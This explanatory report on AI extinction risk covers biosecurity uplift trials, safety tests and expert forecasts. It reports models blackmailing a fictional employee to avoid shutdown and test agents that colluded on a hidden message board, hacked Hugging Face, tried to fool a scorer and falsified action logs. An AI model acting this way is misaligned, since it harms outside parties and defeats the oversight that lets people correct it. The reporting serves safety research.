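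The study also covers only methods that people can already imagine. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think technologies nobody has yet developed may pose the greatest direct risk of extinction, and no study of known weapons can rule out that risk. An attacker could also combine methods, using one to kill people who had survived another. RAND's team did not estimate the probability of extinction.

Vermeer opposes halting AI development because he thinks its benefits are too valuable to give up over such an uncertain danger. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures would help whether the threat came from an AI, a government or an accident.

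### How AI could help people do harm

A person who uses AI as a weapon already has the intent that RAND's list requires, and can act physically. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe as having a near-apocalyptic ideology, wanted to kill on a large scale. It carried out local nerve-agent attacks and tried to make a weapon from anthrax, but lacked the ability to kill on a large scale with biology.

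The concern is that AI could make such ability more common. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a million wants to cause mass death and one in 10,000 has the necessary skill. If the two are unrelated, fewer than one person on Earth would be expected to have both. If AI raised the share with the skill to one in 100, about 80 people would have both, even though no more people wanted to cause mass death.

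Researchers call this kind of help "uplift", meaning the ability AI gives someone beyond what they could do with the internet alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) argues that uplift is likely to differ between groups. A lone beginner mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting. An organised group can pool its skills and equipment to use that information. A state gains less in relative terms because it already has experts, but even a small improvement to a large weapons programme could matter a great deal.

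Much of the discussion of engineered pathogens concerns catastrophe rather than extinction, since no known virus comes close to killing everyone. Extinction would probably require a new pathogen, and experts disagree widely about how likely that is. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that one pair of researchers considered extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at up to 1 in 30 over the coming century.

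One possible new danger is "mirror bacteria", which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made any, but in 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise the bacteria, so an outbreak could infect people and destroy food supplies.

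### Do chatbots help beginners?

The early evidence was mixed. Chan and colleagues describe a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots took under an hour to suggest pathogens that could cause a pandemic. More careful tests then found that chatbots gave little extra help. When OpenAI gave 100 people biological-threat questions, those using GPT-4 did at best slightly better than those with only the internet, and chance could explain the difference. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans people wrote with and without a chatbot.

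Later models could answer much more. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about laboratory problems, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners could use that knowledge. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several leading AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models'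 safeguards.

The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, which suggests many participants used the tools poorly and could gain more with practice. However, most of the problem sets were multiple-choice or short-answer tests, and no participant had to grow cells or handle a virus.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the usual filters for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who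 judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
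| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completion rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completion rate forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |

AI did seem to help with some of the work. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

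So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The results are good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but they don't rule out that AI gave some people dangerous help.

The result surprised many specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict it. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation with a researcher among the trial's senior authors.

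### Is laboratory work still the bottleneck?

Many biologists think information was never the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge (the practical skill people gain by doing experiments). The trial gives this view some support. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what careful handling looks like. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

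A later study of the trial's chat records weakens the argument from tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models often gave participants wrong advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. Some participants may therefore have failed because they followed bad instructions, which developers can fix faster than people can acquire practical skill. Nobody has yet published a trial of the same size with 2026 models, so the effect of better advice on beginners' success is unknown.

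Some biosecurity specialists think lack of experience was always a weak defence. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The trial's results partly support this view. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

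Automation could also replace some of the skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology with programming, found that leading AI agents matched or exceeded human experts. One of OpenAI's models also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA correctly. Chan and colleagues describe another system whose robot arms tended cell cultures about as well as people did. These systems reduce the need for trained laboratory workers, but they still need an expensive laboratory and someone to supply the materials.

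Designing a new pathogen is harder than recreating a known one, and it matters more for extinction. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), requested by the US Department of Defense, examines specialised AI tools trained on biological data. The best known, AlphaFold, learned to predict protein shapes from about 200,000 that scientists had already worked out by experiment. The report found that AI models had limited ability to predict how a microbe causes disease. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the report, explains that good data are scarce outside a few areas such as protein structure. The National Academies therefore treat new data as the earliest sign of new AI abilities and favour restrictions that depend on such signs over blanket limits on research.

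The tools have improved since then. Researchers used the Evo models, which are trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. Chan and colleagues say no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that works in experiments. Such a pathogen would also have to spread well and cause severe disease, and an unusual genome does not guarantee either.

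Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners trying to make biological weapons. Safeguards on chatbots do not cover specialised biological AI tools, however. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 61.5% of the tools that reviewers classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source, so anyone could download and change them.

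The newest cases reported by a developer come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 described five in which scientists had used its chatbot Claude for risky biological research, according to the physician Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*. The company blocked the work voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that Anthropic did not claim that these "working scientists" meant any harm. The cases show that people with laboratory skills bring sensitive work to chatbots, but are not evidence of a weapons programme.

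The trial of beginners is weak evidence of how much AI could help trained people, who already have much of the practical skill that beginners lack. METR wants researchers to start designing trials with teams of experts. It expects these to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to measure than success in a known procedure.

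## What have tests and incidents shown about real AI systems?

In tests, AI models have blackmailed fictional employees to avoid being shut down. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on a real company. Investigators found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. The investigators reported no attempt to seize power beyond what might help the agents pass the test. Developers have since used training to make some kinds of misbehaviour much rarer in tests, but researchers still doubt how well that training holds up in new situations.

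This evidence bears on two of Carlsmith's premises: that some AI systems will seek power nobody intended them to have, and that people will fail to correct them in time.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

Anthropic tests its models with "honeypots", fictional situations that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. In one, researchers tell the model to serve American interests and let it read a company's email. The emails show that an employee named Kyle is about to shut the model down, with senior management's approval, and that he is having an affair.

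*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail. The model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but argued that "being decommissioned would permanently end" its ability to serve American interests. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of reasoning. However, the researchers had given the model that goal, so the test provides little evidence about whether training gives models aims that nobody intended.

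Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from across the industry sometimes behaved this way. Kutasov and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 through the blackmail test and two others, in which a model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average across the three tests, it took the harmful option 22% of the time. In a separate experiment, a model resorted to blackmail in 65% of runs before it received extra training.

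Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists four case studies of tests from summer 2026, in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. Many people would approve of helping some whistleblowers, so a count of such cases can combine harmful acts with acts that are only disobedient.

### Can invented scenarios predict real behaviour?

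A common objection is that contrived scenarios show that a model is capable of harmful acts without showing that it tends to commit them. Researchers write these scenarios so that the harmful act is an obvious way to reach the goal, often with few alternatives. A rate of 22% applies only once a model is in such a situation. If one real task in a million put a model in a similar situation, the same rate would produce about one harmful act per 4.5 million tasks.

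Kutasov and colleagues found some support for the objection. In a test where it could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters do in science fiction. That would be a shallower cause than a lasting drive to survive, but it could still be dangerous, because a model could mistake a real office for a story and send someone a threat.

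Models can also recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how an Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey then altered the model's internal activity during pre-release checks to make it less aware of being tested.

Kutasov and colleagues give another reason to distrust the score. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on thousands of scenarios built like its honeypots, but in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore get a low score on a familiar test and still have a problem that the training did not fix.

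### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is harder to dismiss as contrived, because nobody designed the test to tempt agents into attacking an outside company. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must break into a practice program using one specified weakness. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving hidden data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, which was accidental.

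Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had used an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

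The main events were as follows:

- **May:** agents began using unsanctioned message boards during training, according to OpenAI.
- **26 June:** an agent gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems.
- **4–7 July:** heavy activity by agents caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, replaced the affected system and restarted.
- **8 July:** an agent with an impossible task started the main message board by asking for help. More than 50 others joined within hours.
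- **11 July:** agents gained control of a Hugging Face server and began to spread through the company's systems, where they reached private data.
- **12 July:** many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators do not know why.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Events in early July also suggest how a correction can fail. OpenAI noticed a problem, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing, but agents were exchanging messages again within about a day.

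The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would examine their records and fail them for cheating, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

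### What the agents were trying to do

Early reports said the agents had broken in to steal answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, for example, repeats OpenAI's first account, in which they were after solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and many gave several reasons:

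| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing systems or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

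The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. These objections rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

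These findings match part of the theory of instrumental convergence. The agents collected credentials and computing systems because these might be useful later, although no one had told them to. They were less inclined to preserve themselves. Some ran experiments that risked ending their own runs to gather information for the others, and some pressed reluctant agents to volunteer. This is consistent with the theory, because staying in operation is useful to a system only if it serves the system's aim.

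Most of the deception targeted automated checks. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of them, mostly as obvious tests. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to deceive people. In the clearest cases, agents gave malicious files innocent-sounding descriptions. The investigators could have missed more serious deception.

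There is therefore fairly strong evidence that many agents knowingly broke limits to get a passing score. It does not show that they had a lasting aim to escape human control. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse or how training had produced the behaviour. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as legitimate instructions.

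The investigators could not question the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off its anti-hacking filters for the tests. The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. It made several errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential details, although METR took no payment for the work.

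The rate of misbehaviour in the incident depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 700 attackers were a small share of them. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined it. An agent's behaviour depended heavily on whether its task was possible and what the agents around it were doing, which tests of one agent at a time could miss.

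### Similar incidents elsewhere

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A faulty set-up at an outside testing provider had left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions online. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as at OpenAI.

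Anthropic blamed poor security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults in the models resemble what Wijk and colleagues found at OpenAI. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence and said it "might be the last one we get". The attack fits Carlsmith's description of a warning shot, but the incident itself is not evidence that it will be the last.

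### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

The best evidence that developers can correct such behaviour comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who think the blackmail arose from a gap in training. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chats, which did not teach it how to behave when it could act on its own. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then measured how often it took the harmful option in their three honeypots. The amounts of training are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

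| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to do harm in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

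The advice training is the most informative result because it differed greatly from the test. In training, a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, yet the model then behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself. It also did better on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without that step the model made harmful choices 19% of the time.

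In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through further reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

These results are evidence that training can change more than the exact behaviour it targets. They also give some reason to doubt MIRI's claim that a model's real aims are largely left to chance, though a test of behaviour cannot settle what those aims are. Claude Opus 4.5, trained with these methods, scored 0% on the honeypots, but Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which it would take catastrophic action on its own. They tested mostly smaller models and do not know whether the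 methods will keep working as models become more capable.

They also do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. This limit matters because the agents in the July incident were trying to cheat a scorer. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it had used the methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. If those models include Claude Mythos 5, the methods did not prevent its unauthorised actions online.

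Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging assessment from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues. When they used the obvious method, training on cases like the test, the test score improved but the results of separate audits did not. Their better methods show that wider improvement is possible, but Lindsey's account suggests that developers cannot yet count on it.

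Lindsey also warned that misbehaviour may become harder to detect. Much of what investigators know about the Hugging Face attack comes from reasoning the agents wrote down, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. He reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

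Before the incidents of summer 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seemed "pretty well aligned". He remained very worried that success with these models might not carry over to more capable ones, and no test of current models can rule that out.

### How much time would there be to correct mistakes?

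If AI speeds up AI research, developers could have less time to learn from one generation of models before the next arrives. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for evidence of such a speedup. Its staff reviewed internal performance data, computing use and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

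The earlier pace was that of March 2024 to October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains. Converting METR's estimates into time shows how much the uncertainty matters:

| Estimate | Speed compared with before | Time needed for a year of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Low end, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks | 1.1 times | about 11 months |
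| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times | about 8.5 months |
| Main estimate | 2 times | 6 months |
| High end, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks | 2.9 times | about 4 months |

At the low end, developers would hardly notice the change, while at the high end they would have a third as much time to find and fix a problem before models advanced by the same amount. Outsiders cannot easily check which figure is closer to the truth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Even the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations.

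The finding gives some support to the first step of Good's argument, that machines can help design better machines. It does not establish an intelligence explosion, which would require improvements to keep speeding up. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower.

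In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

AI could speed up safety work too. Wijk and colleagues say that without AI they could not have examined the Hugging Face attack in the time they had. But they found their AI analysts less reliable than human researchers, and their work was difficult to check. The time AI saves safety researchers therefore depends partly on how much of its work people still have to check.

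## How likely do experts and forecasters think extinction is?

Published estimates run from 0% to 99%. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the typical superforecaster put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the typical AI specialist put it at 3%. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 typically answered 5%, but their question also covered permanent disempowerment. All these figures are personal judgements, because there are no past cases to calculate the risk from. Some critics think governments should not rely on them at all.

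### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-founded the Institute, had popularised the idea of superforecasters through research funded by US intelligence, according to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), a news article about the Lancet Commission that later used the tournament's figures.

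Participants wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the median (middle) forecast of each group for two outcomes:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
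| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 is about a fifth of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' is a quarter. Dividing medians from separate questions isn't strictly valid, but the similar ratios suggest that both groups thought most AI catastrophes would leave survivors.

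The 3% comes from only 29 people, who may not be typical of AI specialists. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. These figures appear in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One reader there also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed for months to debate human extinction may have been unusually open to the idea.

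The Institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and were scored on how well they predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%.

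If people who understand others' views also judge the distant future well, the true risk is probably lower than either group's median. But nobody has shown that scoring people on how well they predict others' forecasts identifies accurate long-range forecasters. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them had been discussing forecasts together for years.

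### Why months of argument changed few minds

The Institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments, but even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. The sceptics argued that killing people in remote places would bring an AI little benefit for the effort, and that past predictions about advanced AI had often been wrong. The worried participants replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

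Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed. This is easier when no result will soon prove a forecast wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. These findings fit the suggested explanation but don't show which side was right, since sceptics can also look for evidence that supports their beliefs.

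The format probably made persuasion harder. Former participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies, reading hastily written notes and working with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One said they had changed their mind in many good conversations but perhaps never in a comment thread.

### How the short-term forecasts have fared

The tournament also asked about events that would happen soon enough to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to have a known answer. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more:

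| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
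| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Participants who did better on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did worse. The tournament's data therefore don't support the conclusion that the experts were also closer to the truth about extinction.

The errors do weaken one reason for a low estimate, which is the belief that advanced AI is a long way off. A survey after the tournament shows how much that belief mattered. It asked participants to suppose that AGI, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy just as deeply, arrived by 2070:

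| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes it by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs slightly from the tournament's main results because only 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts answered these questions. Without the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070, the experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters'. With that assumption and a century more for things to go wrong, it is little more than twice the superforecasters' figure. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. A superforecaster who now expects AGI much sooner has reason to raise their 2022 estimate, perhaps several times over, but would still be far below MIRI's 90%.

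### What AI researchers answer in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 people from autumn 2023, about 15% of those they contacted. They put the question about extinction in several ways and gave each version to a random group:

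| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Machines that outperform people at every task have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

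The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Neither the means nor the medians represent a consensus. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

The second row shows that wording can change the answers a lot. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Yet the median for this narrower question was twice as high. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The last question asked people to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from good to bad, which may explain its lower mean.

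These figures also aren't directly comparable to the tournament's 0.38% and 3%, because the survey covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and most versions of its question had no deadline. A researcher who expected AI systems to permanently disempower humanity in 2150 without killing anyone would answer "yes" to the survey's first question and "no" to the tournament's.

In the 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047, but the median estimates of extinction or disempowerment did not change. Unlike the superforecasters, many researchers seem to have treated the speed of progress and its danger as largely separate questions.

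Critics said the AI Impacts survey invited alarming answers, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how it framed the questions about extinction. Researchers at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that this threat was not their main concern. Both findings can be true, because a researcher may see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about a harm that is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

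### Newer panels and surveys

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

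| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are estimates of catastrophe, not extinction. The closest comparison is with the tournament's AI experts, who in 2022 estimated a 12% chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. The newer panel gave a lower figure even when told to assume rapid progress. The comparison is rough because the wording differed slightly. One likely reason for the lower figure is that the Institute recruited a larger and more varied group of experts.

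Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030. Superforecasters also gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. A forecaster can therefore give extinction a low probability and still strongly expect AI to cause serious harm.

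*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. This does not show how likely they think extinction is, since someone who puts the chance at 1% might still find the risk unacceptable.

Who is surveyed can affect the result more than how the question is worded. In March 2026, Harvard University hosted a talk and debate about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That is about ten times the AI Impacts median for a similar question, although the Harvard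 respondents were asked to assume "unimpeded" AI development. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median afterwards was 70%. These people chose to attend an event about the book, so they are not a representative sample of the public or of AI researchers.

### Individual estimates

AI researchers often call their personal estimate of catastrophe "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. The term reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His colleague Hubinger then gave his own estimate of more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

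The best-known figures refer to different outcomes. Those below are all personal judgements, taken from Anderson's article, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

| Person | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
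| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | 20% | "Annihilation" |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99% | AI causes an existential catastrophe |
| Yann LeCun, AI scientist | Effectively zero | The same |

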